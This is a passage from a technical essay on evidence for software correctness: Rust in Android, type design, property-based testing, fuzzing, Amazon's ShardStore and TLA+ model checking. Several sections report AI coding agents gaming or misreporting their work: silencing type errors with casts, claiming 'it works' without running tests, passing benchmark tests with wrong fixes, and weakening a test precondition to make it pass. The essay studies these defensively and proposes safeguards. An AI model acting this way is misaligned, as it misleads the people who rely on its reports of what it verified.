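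Google's use of Rust in its Android operating system is a much larger case. It concerns *memory-safety* bugs, where a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, such as past the end of an array. Attackers value these bugs, and C and C++ rely on programmers to avoid them by being careful. Rust prevents them with the ownership rules and some run-time checks. Memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 (ThreatDown), and their yearly number fell from 223 to fewer than 50 (The Hacker News, 2025). In 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time, according to Google's figures in *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

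Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, also estimates how common memory-safety bugs are. In Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, a buffer overflow that it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in the historical data for C and C++. A rate based on a single bug is very uncertain, but even if the true rate were five times as high, the C and C++ rate would still be 1,000 times the Rust rate. A bigger worry is that the two figures may not be comparable, because the C and C++ figure is historical, while the Rust code is recent and attackers have had less time to find bugs in it.

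The one bug was in *unsafe* Rust, where the programmer may perform operations that the compiler can't check. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. So the bug is not evidence against the ownership rules, but it shows that a claim about "Rust code" depends on people reviewing that 4%.

Google's engineers also roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and Rust reviews take about 25% less time. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size from largely overlapping groups of developers, but nobody assigned the work to a language at random, so engineers may prefer Rust for work that would go well anyway.

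### When the rules change

The most practical objection to tight types is that a bank's rules change more often than anyone wants to redesign its data types. Sean Goedecke makes this objection in *'Make invalid states unrepresentable' considered harmful* (2025), arguing that code should be more flexible than the model of the business behind it. He warns that something will eventually force you to break your constraints.

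For the bank, this might be a court order to freeze an account that a customer has already closed. With the three original fields, a clerk could record it the same afternoon, but "closed and frozen" was one of the five illegal rows, so functions written on the assumption that it never occurred would have no code to handle it. With `Status`, a programmer has to add a fourth case, update the functions that use the type, and convert the stored data. The compiler then lists every function that has no branch for the new case. A Scala programmer in the discussion *Type signatures as the human-AI contract* counts this as a benefit, because the compiler forces him to address every affected place.

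Using types to rule out invalid states is less practical when the rules are intricate. Wayne's newsletter *Making Illegal States Unrepresentable* starts with a contact who must have an email address or a postal address, which a type with three cases can express. Wayne then adds three kinds of phone number. A contact without an email address now needs either a postal address and at least one phone number, or at least two phone numbers. On the most natural reading, 27 of the 32 combinations are legal. A type with 27 cases would be unwieldy, while a function that tests the rules needs only a few lines.

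Some data is also incomplete rather than invalid. If a user hasn't named an emergency contact, the company may want to save the record anyway and block the account until the user names one, so the type has to allow a missing contact. It seems sensible to build the rules that rarely change into the structure of the data and to enforce the others with checks.

### Outside data and casts

A compiler checks a program, but not the files and messages that the program will receive. These still need a check at run time, and programmers can easily make it look as though they have one. *Type Driven Development* (2026), a series of articles on programming with types, gives this TypeScript example:

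```
function unsafeParse(s: string): MyType {
  return JSON.parse(s) as MyType
}
```

`JSON.parse` turns JSON text into a value of unknown shape. Adding `as MyType` is a *cast*, which makes the compiler treat the value as a `MyType` without checking it. If another bank sends an amount of "thirty", the function returns it under the wrong type, and the program fails somewhere else or not at all. TypeScript removes its types before the program runs, so nothing checks the value against the declaration later. The remedy in the series is the smart constructor, which inspects the value and can fail.

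An AI agent can also silence a compiler error with a cast, which leaves the type mismatch in place. TypeScript's catch-all type `any` has a similar effect. Anyone who accepts "it compiles" as evidence from an agent therefore needs to know how many casts and uses of `any` the code contains. Both are visible in the source code. The bank could make its build fail if a cast appears outside the module that parses input. As long as the agent can't edit that rule, reviewers could then concentrate on that module.

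*LACUNA* (2026) addresses a related problem, agents that write and run new code while a program is running. Python runs such code without checking it first, so errors appear only when the faulty line executes. *LACUNA* uses Scala, a statically typed language, and calls the compiler again on each new piece of code, as if a programmer had written it at that point in the program.

### Coding agents in typed and untyped languages

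A type checker can also be used earlier, while a language model is still writing code. A model writes one *token* at a time, which is a short piece of text such as a word or a bracket. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, check each token as the model proposes it. If no continuation could make the partial program well-typed, their system discards the token and draws another. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs text. The system rejects a comma here but allows `.toString()`, which converts the number to text.

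An ordinary compiler can't do this because it checks only finished programs, so Mündler and colleagues had to build a search for chains of operations that lead from the current type to the required type. They tested six open models on short TypeScript exercises from two standard collections. When the models wrote new programs or translated existing ones, compilation errors fell by 75.3% on one collection and 52.1% on the other. Generation took about 40% to 50% longer.

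The gain in working programs was much smaller. The share of correct solutions rose by 3.5% in relative terms for new programs and by 5% for translations. The strongest model's share rose from 79.6% to 81.8% on one collection. Most of its programs compiled without help, and a program that compiles may still produce wrong results. The gain was 37% for repairing code that did not compile. The models were small, with at most 34 billion parameters, and the researchers expect stronger ones to make fewer type errors on exercises this easy.

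The study also found that 94% of the compilation errors were type errors. This figure doesn't cover programs that compile but do the wrong thing. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* applies the figure too broadly when it invites readers to imagine their projects if 94% of their failures went away. GitHub has firmer data on usage. In August 2025, TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript to become the most used language on the site.

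Comparisons of coding agents across languages have given mixed results. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) followed one company's codebase as the company switched from Anthropic's Opus to GLM, which it ran on its own machines. The share of recorded changes that were fixes rose from 41.7% to 63.3% in TypeScript and from 48.4% to 86.8% in Python. The study's explanation is that the TypeScript compiler exposed some of the weaker model's mistakes while the agent was still working, before they needed separate fixes. That is plausible, and the gap between the languages after the switch is too large to be chance. But the two languages may have served different parts of the product, and the gap before the switch, based on 48 and 95 changes, could easily be chance.

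*LoLBench* (2026) tested 28 agents on long tasks in large software projects and found no simple advantage for types. The average pass rate on tests that the new code was supposed to satisfy was 48.5% for C and C++, 46.3% for Rust, 31.7% for Python, 21.7% for TypeScript, 13.5% for Go and 6.0% for Java. Python, the only untyped language tested, ranked third. The tasks came from different projects in each language, so the ranking may largely reflect how hard those projects were.

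Programmers who work with agents also disagree. The Scala programmer quoted earlier says AI writes over 90% of his code and he mainly reviews the type signatures, which state what each function accepts and returns. In his experience, an agent fixes a type error in one step because the error message includes the line and the expected type, whereas after a failed test the agent first has to work out what the test was for. Another participant agrees that strong types help, but finds that agents also do well in Python if they have good tests.

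Armin Ronacher, a programmer who likes Rust and TypeScript, is more sceptical. His *In Support Of Shitty Types* (2025) reports that adding type checks to an agent's working loop made its results worse in his own tests. The agent would get the code running, find type errors much later, and then use up much of its context window fixing them. Checking after every edit used up even more. The models also sometimes misinterpreted elaborate types. Go worked best for him because its types are simple and its compiler enforces them strictly.

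These are one person's trials with the agents of mid-2025, and newer models may read complicated types better. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) offers some support for that. Prompting models to reason in a structured way before writing code raised their results by 6.27% in statically typed languages and 3.18% in dynamically typed ones, so better reasoning may help models benefit from types. Ronacher also objects mainly to libraries whose types are small programs in themselves, whereas `Status` has three cases with plain names, and an agent that forgets one gets an error message naming it.

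## Evidence from running the program

A type checker can't detect a `transfer` that takes its fee from the wrong account, but running the function exposes the mistake if somebody compares the new balances with the correct ones. Most programmers do this with *unit tests*, each of which specifies an input and its expected output. For example, a test might check that balances of 100 and 50 become 70 and 80 when n = 30. A unit test covers only a case its author thought of. *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) quotes a Jane Street developer who said that bugs "are always going to happen in cases you didn't think of".

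### From a property to a counterexample

A *property-based test* leaves the choice of inputs to the computer. The programmer writes a property and a *generator*, which is code that produces random inputs of the right kind. Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, presented a tool for such tests in about 300 lines of the language Haskell. For `transfer`, a test could look like this:

```
generator:
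    make 1,000 accounts with random balances from 1 to 1,000
    pick a and b at random from these accounts
    pick n at random from 1 to the balance of a
property:
    before = sum of all balances
    transfer(a, b, n)
    sum of all balances = before
```

The tool draws an input, calls the function, checks the property and repeats. QuickCheck does this up to 100 times by default, stopping at the first failure. It begins with small inputs and gradually enlarges them, partly because a small counterexample is easier to understand.

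Eventually the generator picks the same account for a and b, so this time nobody has to think of that case. With 100 in the account and n = 30, the function again writes 70 and then 130, and the test fails because the sum has risen.

The failing input contains 1,000 random balances, of which 999 are irrelevant. Most tools therefore *shrink* it. They try simpler versions of the input, keep any version that still fails, and repeat until none of the simpler versions they can generate fails. Here the tool can remove the other accounts and lower the balance and the amount until it is left with one account holding 1 and a transfer of 1 from that account to itself, which leaves the account holding 2. The original QuickCheck did not shrink inputs. Claessen and Hughes credit a user, Andy Gill, with extending the tool to do so.

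A failure may also mean that the property is wrong. Claessen and Hughes tested their own unification program, which looks for values of variables that make two expressions equal, and found errors in its specification but none in the program. They say getting the specification right was perhaps more work than writing the program.

### The generator decides what the test covers

With 1,000 accounts, the generator picks the same account twice in one test out of 1,000. The chance that 100 tests include at least one such transfer is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 10%, so the buggy function passes nine times out of ten. With 3 accounts, this happens in a third of the tests, and the chance that all 100 miss the bug is about 2 in a billion billion. The property and the code are the same in both cases. This generator also never produces a transfer larger than the account's balance, so a separate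 test is needed to check that the function refuses one.

Preconditions can hide the bug. QuickCheck lets a programmer attach a condition to a property and discards inputs that don't meet it. The bank's specification requires a and b to be different accounts. If the tester copies that condition into the test, QuickCheck discards exactly the transfers that create money. The test still correctly checks `transfer` against its specification, but somebody also has to check that the rest of the program never calls `transfer` with the same account twice, for example by testing from the customer's request onwards.

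Discarding inputs can also skew the mix of those that remain. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list, and discarded lists that were out of order. Short random lists are much more likely to be in order than long ones. Of the 100 tests that counted, 49 used an empty list, 32 used a list with one element, and only 19 used a longer list. In their unification tests, every property passed, but over 95% of the cases were trivial. A custom generator reduced that to between 20% and 25%. Claessen and Hughes warn of a "false sense of security" and recommend checking the distribution of the inputs, which QuickCheck can print.

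Extreme values need similar care. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) compares Java's absolute value function with a proved version on 1,000 inputs. Their results differ only at −2,147,483,648. Java's ordinary integers stop at 2,147,483,647, so Java's function can't return the positive counterpart and returns the negative number instead. Only one in about 4.3 billion integers triggers this, and 1,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random would almost certainly miss it, so the demonstration must have included extreme values on purpose.

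### What a clean run supports

Suppose the program fails on a fraction p of the inputs the generator produces. If the draws are independent, N tests all pass with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues use this formula in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* to show that 1,000 tests miss a bug affecting one input in 10,000 about 90% of the time.

The formula also works in the other direction. After N passes, we can ask how large p would have to be for a clean run to have had only a 5% chance:

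```
(1 − p)^N = 0.05
N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3 / N        (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

After N passes with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. That bound is 3% after 100 passes and 0.1% after 3,000. In the test with 1,000 accounts, the true failure rate is 0.1%, so a developer who reports a rate below 3% after 100 passes is right, even though the bug is still there. A 95% chance of finding it takes about 3,000 tests with the 1,000-account generator but only 8 with the 3-account version.

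The failure rate applies only to inputs with the same distribution as the generator's. If the generator always picks two different accounts, ten million passes put the failure rate below 3 in 10 million but give no evidence about transfers from an account to itself. Customers may make such transfers more often than the generator does, and if they contain a bug, a thief who discovers it will make only those transfers. A low failure rate on random inputs is therefore weak reassurance for software that people attack.

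Claessen and Hughes defend choosing test inputs at random by citing two earlier comparisons, which found only a small advantage in dividing the inputs into classes and testing each one. According to the survey they quote, running 20% more random tests would cancel that advantage.

### Fuzzing and run-time assertions

*Fuzzing* is older than property-based testing and needs less preparation. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or damaged inputs and watches for crashes. Many fuzzers, including the popular AFL, start with a few valid files and alter some of the bytes. If an altered file makes the program execute code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps that file and alters it further. The only property a fuzzer needs is that the program should not crash or misuse memory. Goldstein and colleagues say that engineers typically fuzz complete systems and use property-based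 tests to find logical errors in smaller modules.

A fuzzer aimed at the bank's payment service might discover that an amount with 400 digits crashes the parser. It could also send a transfer from an account to itself and report nothing, because creating 30 dollars doesn't crash anything. A *run-time assertion* can turn the error into a crash. It is a check inside the program that stops it if a stated condition is false:

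```
transfer(a, b, n):
    x = balance of a
    y = balance of b
    if n > x: refuse
    balance of a = x - n
    balance of b = y + n
    assert balance of a + balance of b = x + y
```

For the transfer of 30 from an account to itself, x + y is 200 and the new sum is 130 + 130 = 260, so the assertion fails and the fuzzer reports the failure. The assertion has to come after both writes, and it would miss money taken from a third account.

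Assertions can stay in the program after release. The bank can then undo a faulty transfer before anyone spends the money, and it collects evidence about the inputs that customers send. If 10 million transfers go through without a failed assertion, the rate of this error is below about 3 in 10 million for transfers like those. However, someone has to decide what happens when an assertion fails. A bank can refuse the transfer, but software that controls an aircraft in flight can't simply stop.

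Checking an answer often takes less computation than finding it. Claessen and Hughes describe a proposal by Blum and Kannan that, for this reason, programs should always check their own output. In the division example, the program only has to confirm that x = r + y × q and that 0 ≤ r < y. This check takes one multiplication, no matter how many subtractions the program used to find the answer.

### Sixteen bugs in a storage system

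*Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), the most detailed industrial account, describes how Amazon checked ShardStore with random tests and reference models. Amazon was starting to use ShardStore to write customers' data to disk in its S3 storage service. The program had more than 40,000 lines of Rust and already stored hundreds of petabytes. The engineers considered a full proof impractical because the program was so large and changed so often, so they wrote a simple reference model of each component instead. For example, ShardStore keeps its index in a complex structure on disk, while the model uses a hash table, an ordinary lookup table in memory. The models total 450 lines, about 1% of the size of the implementation.

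Each test generates a random sequence of operations, such as storing a value, reading one, reclaiming disk space or restarting. It applies every operation to both ShardStore and the model, compares the results, and checks that both hold the same data. Amazon runs tens of millions of these sequences before every deployment.

The engineers faced a version of the same-account problem. If a test picks the keys for reading and writing independently, they will "rarely coincide", and almost every read will be for a key that was never written. So the generator is biased toward keys that the test has already written, but sometimes picks others. Bornholt and colleagues use such biases sparingly, because a bias builds the tester's assumptions into the test. They also tried imitating the object sizes and the mix of reads and writes in real traffic, but this had no effect.

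The tests also simulate crashes, so the engineers extended the models to define which recent writes a crash may lose. One bug occurred only when a record ran just past the end of a disk page, a crash lost the second page but not the first, and the last bytes of a random identifier matched the marker that opens a record. After a restart, a clean-up could then mistake the damaged record for a valid one and lose the good record written after it. A person would be unlikely to write a unit test for this case, but the random tests found it on the developer's machine before the code went to review. Shrinking reduced another failing sequence from 61 operations, including 9 crashes and 226 kilobytes of writes, to 6 operations, including one crash and 2 bytes of writes.

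The whole effort stopped 16 bugs from reaching production. Property-based tests found the ten that did not involve concurrency. Tools that explore different orderings of simultaneous operations found the other six, using a method closer to the one in the next section. Two of the 16 bugs were mistakes in the reference models.

The tests also missed a bug, which a colleague caught by reading the code. Every test had used a cache so large that the code for a cache miss hardly ever ran. When the team made the cache smaller, the tests found the bug. The team then began measuring which parts of the program the tests reached. Bornholt and colleagues knew of no missed bug that had reached production, though they could not rule it out. Nobody built a second ShardStore without these tests, so the study can't show how many of the 16 bugs Amazon would have found anyway.

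Two specialists worked on the project full-time for nine months, and a third joined for three. The models and checks are about a fifth the size of the implementation, whereas the proof projects the engineers cite needed 3 to 10 times as much proof as code. Ordinary engineers then took over most of the work. According to the slides of a talk on the project, *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key value Storage Node*, a third of them had written models or checks of their own. Amazon later combined random testing with a proved model for Cedar, its system for access rules. Vojdani reports that the proofs revealed 4 bugs in Cedar and the random tests revealed another 21.

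### Measuring the tests

To compare kinds of tests, researchers need programs with known bugs. Code coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests execute, can't distinguish a property-based test from a unit test that follows the same path. *Teralizer* (2025) gives the example of an absolute-value function that returns x if x ≥ 0 and −x otherwise. Suppose a programmer types x = 0 instead of x ≥ 0. The unit test "the absolute value of 0 is 0" still passes, but a property-based test that tries positive numbers soon fails, because the function returns −5 for 5. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing generators, also rejects code coverage because higher coverage does not always mean finding more bugs. Both use mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program and was used earlier to measure specifications.

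Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, apply it to 40 projects that use Hypothesis, the most popular property-based testing tool for Python. The average property-based test found about 50 times as many planted faults as the average unit test. But a property-based test runs many inputs, takes longer to write and may exercise more of the program, so the advantage per hour of a programmer's time is probably much smaller. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Of the faults the property-based tests found, they found 76% within the first 20 inputs. This is encouraging for anyone who wants fast tests, but the figure excludes faults that no test found, which would usually include the same-account bug with 1,000 accounts.

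Property-based tests that looked for exceptions (errors that interrupt the program), checked types, or checked whether a collection contained an item were over 19 times as effective as other property-based tests. These properties are among the simplest to write, so a team without a full specification can still benefit a lot from property-based testing.

The evidence from Jane Street is testimony from 30 interviews by Goldstein and colleagues, mostly with experienced users of property-based testing. Those experienced users who gave a figure had a median of six years with the technique. In 10 of the interviews, participants said that property-based tests had found bugs that other methods had missed. In 18, they talked about the value of properties in code review, where a reader can check one short property instead of thousands of lines of examples. Participants found generators hard to write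 and complained that they got little feedback on how well their tests were working. The lack of feedback is serious because a test that passes only because its generator is poor looks the same as one that passes because the program is correct.

The sample favours property-based testing. The researchers looked for critics and found two, and they acknowledge an interest in the outcome because they develop the technique themselves. The interviews are good evidence that experienced programmers find it worth the trouble, but they don't reliably show how a typical team would fare.

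### When an AI system has to pass the tests

An AI agent can report that a test succeeded when it never ran the test. Vojdani asked Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to build a program and validate it. The program gave wrong results on simple cases, and the model then admitted that it had written "it works" in the project's description without running the demonstration. Rerunning the tests exposes false reports like this one, but it doesn't detect wrong code that passes them.

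Benchmarks for coding models usually grade a program by running a fixed set of tests, which incorrect programs can pass. Amrollahi and colleagues collect several audits. When researchers added tests to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, about a third of the solutions that had passed now failed. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix reported problems in real Python projects. One audit classified 55% of the successful fixes it examined as suspicious, a looser category than wrong. Another added AI-generated tests and found 92 incorrect fixes that had counted as successes. These had inflated scores by 6 to 7 percentage points. Amrollahi and colleagues also see a risk in training, because every correct program passes a valid set of tests but so do many incorrect ones, and rewarding a model for passing does not favor the correct ones.

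Their own experiments are more favorable to tests. On one set of 153 small tasks, unit tests rejected about 40% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. The model could not prove any of the programs that passed wrong, and the researchers concede that most of these are probably correct.

They also formalised six bugs from projects in SWE-bench, each of which had passed its project's tests until somebody reported it. They chose the six from about twenty attempts, for clarity. The cases are more useful for seeing what the tests lacked than for showing that tests miss bugs, because all six had been merged, and a bug that the tests had caught would normally not have been. One function was supposed to list the rearrangements of a list in which no element keeps its place, but it compared each candidate with the sorted version of the list instead of the list itself. The function therefore worked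 when the list was already sorted. Given [1, 0], it accepted [1, 0], where nothing has moved.

A property-based test would have caught this bug almost immediately, since five of the six possible orders of a three-element list expose it. The researchers conclude that benchmarks need proofs, but at least in this case the weakness was the fixed list of examples, and random inputs would have fixed it with much less work than a proof.

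The same remedy could help settle the argument over Anthropic's C compiler. De Moura's claim in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that the compiler will not generalise looks too strong for the compiler as a whole, because it compiles Linux and databases, whose code is far too large and varied for a table of fixed values to handle. But those programs are also fixed tests, which the agents could try repeatedly. An engineer could generate random C programs, compile each one with both this compiler and an established one, run both versions and compare their outputs. If the outputs matched for all of 30,000 programs, the rate of disagreement would be below about 1 in 10,000 for programs of that kind. Hard-coded answers would be little use, because the agents couldn't know the programs in advance.

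A fixed test suite is better evidence if it existed before the AI system started work. De Moura describes an experiment in which a Claude agent translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. The translation passed zlib's existing test suite, which was free of the agent's misreadings because people had written it for the original. This showed that the two versions agree on the inputs in the suite, which is weaker than De Moura's claim that it confirmed they behave equivalently. Compression also suits random testing because decompressing a compressed file must return the original. Testing this requires no expected outputs, though a function that compresses nothing would pass.

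AI agents can also write the properties. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* describes an agent, built on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, that reads a Python package and infers properties from its code and documentation. It then writes and runs the tests, checks whether each failure is a real bug, and drafts a report for the developers. This check is necessary because the agent may have inferred a property that the package was never meant to have. Documentation is the safer source, since a property inferred from faulty code may repeat the fault.

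This removes much of the work that the programmers at Jane Street complained about, but it gives the agent a new way to make a failing test pass without fixing the code. If the same-account test fails, the bank's agent can fix `transfer` or add "a and b are different" to the test as a precondition, and in either case it can truthfully report that all tests pass. The precondition is one short line, and it looks reasonable because the specification contains it too. The bank could keep the properties and generators in files that the agent can't edit, and have the test report include how many inputs the tool discarded and how many transfers were from an account to itself.

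## Evidence from exploring every state of a design

The tests in the previous section ran one transfer at a time, but a bank handles many at once. Suppose account a holds 100, accounts b and c are empty, and two requests arrive together, one to move 80 from a to b and the other to move 80 from a to c. Each transfer reads the balance of a, checks that it covers the payment, and then writes the new balances. If both read 100 before either writes, both checks succeed and both transfers write 20 into a. The accounts end at 20, 80 and 80, for a total of 180 instead of the original 100.

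Either transfer would be correct if it ran alone. A random test finds the bug only if the two runs happen to overlap in the right way, so a test that fails may pass when the developer runs it again. *Model checking* removes this element of chance by searching the design instead of running the code. An engineer writes a *model*, which consists of variables, their starting values, and the steps that can change them. A *state* is one assignment of values to all the variables. The model checker begins at the starting state, tries every possible step from each state it reaches, and stops when no step leads to a new state. It checks the invariant in every state. If a state violates the invariant, the checker prints a *trace*, the list of steps that led there.

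### The two transfers in TLA+

The main notation for such models is TLA+, which Leslie Lamport designed. Most of its users check their models with a program called TLC. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies use TLA+ for critical infrastructure, including the databases CosmosDB and MongoDB. Here is the bank's design, without the header lines. Each transfer has the name of the account it pays.

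```
T == {"b", "c"}

Init ==
    /\ bal   = [a |-> 100, b |-> 0, c |-> 0]
    /\ stage = [t \in T |-> "new"]
    /\ seen  = [t \in T |-> 0]

Read(t) ==
    /\ stage[t] = "new"
    /\ seen'  = [seen EXCEPT ![t] = bal["a"]]
    /\ stage' = [stage EXCEPT ![t] =
                   IF bal["a"] >= 80 THEN "checked" ELSE "refused"]
    /\ bal'   = bal

Write(t) ==
    /\ stage[t] = "checked"
    /\ bal'   = [bal EXCEPT !["a"] = seen[t] - 80, ![t] = 80]
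    /\ stage' = [stage EXCEPT ![t] = "done"]
    /\ seen'  = seen

Next == \E t \in T : Read(t) \/ Write(t)

MoneyKept == bal["a"] + bal["b"] + bal["c"] = 100
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and `\E t \in T` means "for some t in T". A variable with a prime, such as `bal'`, stands for its value after the step. `Read` stores the balance of `a` in `seen`, and `Write` later calculates from that stored number, which may be out of date. `MoneyKept` can serve as the invariant because the model changes both balances in a single step, whereas in the code the money is briefly in neither account.

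Each transfer has to read before it writes, which leaves six possible orders for the four steps:

| Order | Number of orders | Final a, b, c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transfer to b finishes before the other reads | 1 | 20, 80, 0 | 100 |
| The transfer to c finishes before the other reads | 1 | 20, 0, 80 | 100 |
| Both reads come before both writes | 4 | 20, 80, 80 | 180 |

TLC doesn't have to go through the orders one by one, because different orders often pass through the same state. This model has 11 reachable states, and one of them violates `MoneyKept`. The trace is:

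```
Start         a = 100   b = 0    c = 0
Read("b")     a = 100   b = 0    c = 0     (b has seen 100)
Read("c")     a = 100   b = 0    c = 0     (c has seen 100)
Write("b")    a = 20    b = 80   c = 0
Write("c")    a = 20    b = 80   c = 80    total 180
```

(By default, TLC also reports an error when a state allows no further step. Here those states are finished transfers, so the engineer would turn that check off.) No balance is negative in any of the 11 states, so a bank that checked only for negative balances would have found no error.

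One remedy is a lock that lets only one transfer at a time use account a. In the model, `Read` and `Write` then become a single step. The corrected model has five reachable states, and the total is 100 in all of them.

### State explosion and small models

The steps of ten such transfers can happen in about 2.4 million billion different orders. The number of states grows more slowly, but still too fast. If account a holds enough money for every transfer, each transfer can be new, checked or done, so there are at least 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 states for ten transfers and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Every extra account, possible balance or message that the network might lose multiplies the number again. This growth is called *state explosion*. Engineers deal with it mainly by keeping the model small, with two or three machines and a handful of values.

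The search then covers every state of the small model but does not check larger ones. With only one transfer, the faulty design has three states, and the total is correct in all of them. The bug needs two transfers to appear, and another bug might need three, or a crash, which this model leaves out. A proof can cover any number of transfers, but it takes more work.

An engineer can sometimes argue that a small model is enough. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) checked his restaurant's card payment software, which must keep the cash register, card terminal and payment processor in agreement. The software uses amounts only to check whether the processor approved less than the bill, so a model with two amounts, 10 and 5, covers every case that a single payment can produce. Each search before the repair reached 43 to 103 states and took less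 than a second.

The software passed when the model allowed only the failures it was designed for, such as a lost request. Dubray then allowed five other events, one at a time, and each led to a violation. In the most serious case, a member of staff cancels while the payment request is still on its way. The register shows "cancelled", but the customer can still tap a card and pay, and the software keeps no record that would let it find the payment later. This model covered only one payment attempt, so he built another with two, and TLC found that a customer could pay on both. When he checked the repaired software, TLC found a defect in the repair.

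### Model checking at Amazon

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes ten large systems where TLA+ revealed subtle bugs or gave engineers the confidence to make aggressive optimisations. One was DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Its designer had tested it with simulated message loss, run long stress tests and written informal proofs that had already exposed several bugs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a model in a couple of weeks. The model checker TLC, running on ten servers, found that a particular sequence of failures and recoveries could lose data. The shortest trace leading to the bug had 35 steps.

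Another team knew about a bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing a model, and TLC found the bug in seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but when he added it to the model, TLC found that the problem could still occur in a different way, and only a stronger fix passed the check.

Enthusiasts wrote these accounts about their own projects, and nobody measured what extra testing would have found in the same number of weeks. The DynamoDB case is still convincing because the designer had already tried the alternatives thoroughly on the same design. In another case, two engineers wrote quite different models of one algorithm and found the same bug.

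The claim that engineers at every level can get useful results from TLA+ within two to three weeks has held up less well. Brooker and Desai (2025), in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, report that as its use spread, many engineers struggled to learn it and become productive. Some of the first users had taught themselves in their spare time, so they were probably unusually keen. Amazon now also uses P, a language that describes a design as a set of state machines that send each other messages, which is how its programmers already picture their systems. Amazon used P to remove several design bugs when it changed its S3 storage service so that a read always returns the latest write. Modelling a protocol of the Aurora database in P and TLA+ also revealed a way to cut the network round trips for some transactions from 2 to 1.5.

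Both accounts acknowledge a kind of failure that these searches miss. If a server slows down briefly, its clients may stop waiting and resend their requests, which adds load and slows it further. Every step is allowed and the system still makes progress, but customers can't use it. Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to predict this with a model checker, and Brooker and Desai increasingly rely on simulation for it.

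### Checking the code against the model

In the bank's corrected model, a transfer is one step. If the programmer takes the lock after reading the balance instead of before, the code still creates money, but TLC's result stays the same because TLC checks only the model. Amazon's engineers usually asked how they could know that the code implements the checked design, and Newcombe and colleagues answered, "we do not know".

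*Trace validation* narrows this gap. Programmers add log statements at the points in the code that correspond to steps in the model, run the system, and give the log to the model checker, which looks for a matching path through the model. A log in which two transfers both read 100 before either writes matches no path through the corrected model, so it would expose the misplaced lock. A mismatch can also mean that the model or the logging is wrong, so somebody has to find the cause. A match covers only the logged runs, so, like a passing test, it doesn't show that the code follows the model in other runs.

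Microsoft uses this method for CCF, a platform behind one of its tamper-proof ledger services. Several machines each keep a copy of one list of transactions and must agree on its order even when some fail. Once one machine applies an entry at a given position, no other machine may apply a different entry there. CCF's protocol started as Raft, a well-known algorithm in which the machines elect a leader by majority vote and copy its list. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, explain that Microsoft has changed the protocol so much that it is now an unproven algorithm.

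The team adapted an existing TLA+ model of Raft and compared it with logs from the 63,000-line C++ program. Together, model checking and trace validation found six subtle bugs in the design and the code before they could affect production. CCF merges an average of 16 changes a week, and the checks are part of the pipeline that automatically tests them. In 2023, Amazon built a similar tool for P that compares logs with the P model during testing and in live use.

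Trace validation can't detect a mistake that the logs share with the model. Dubray recorded his logs with an emulator, a program that imitates the payment processor. When the software sent the same payment request twice, it was designed to read the payment's identifier from a particular field of the error message, and the emulator included that field. A single request to the processor's own test service showed that the real message has no such field, so a recovery procedure that worked in the model and the emulator could never start. In Jackson's terms, an assumption about the environment was false.

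### When an AI system writes the model

Cheng and colleagues say that experts need months or years to model a real system, so AI systems that could do it would save much of that effort. In their benchmark, SysMoBench, an AI system is given the source code of one of eleven real systems and must write a TLA+ model of it. The benchmark then checks whether the syntax is valid, whether TLC can run the model, whether logs from the real system match it, and whether invariants written by experts hold. It counts the best of five attempts.

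The simplest task is a spinlock, a lock that waiting threads keep trying until it is free. On this task, four language models from 2025 scored between 80% and 100% on the comparison with real logs. On Etcd, a widely used system with its own implementation of Raft, only Claude Sonnet 4 reached this comparison. Its best score was 15.38%, from an agent that translated the code statement by statement. The AI systems sometimes imitated classic TLA+ models from their training data and left out what was specific to the code in front of them. A TLA+ model produced this way may describe Raft well, but it is poor evidence about Etcd. Across the benchmark, the generated TLA+ models violated 41.9% of the liveness properties but only 8.3% of the safety properties.

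Dubray (2026), in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, repeated the exercise with four newer Claude models, which wrote their specifications mainly in JavaScript. He cut the logs into windows, each containing the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. On the spinlock, all four specifications passed every check except the comparison with the logs:

| AI model | Windows matched, out of 28 | Distinct states reached in the search |
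|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 |
| Fable 5 | 14 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 1 |

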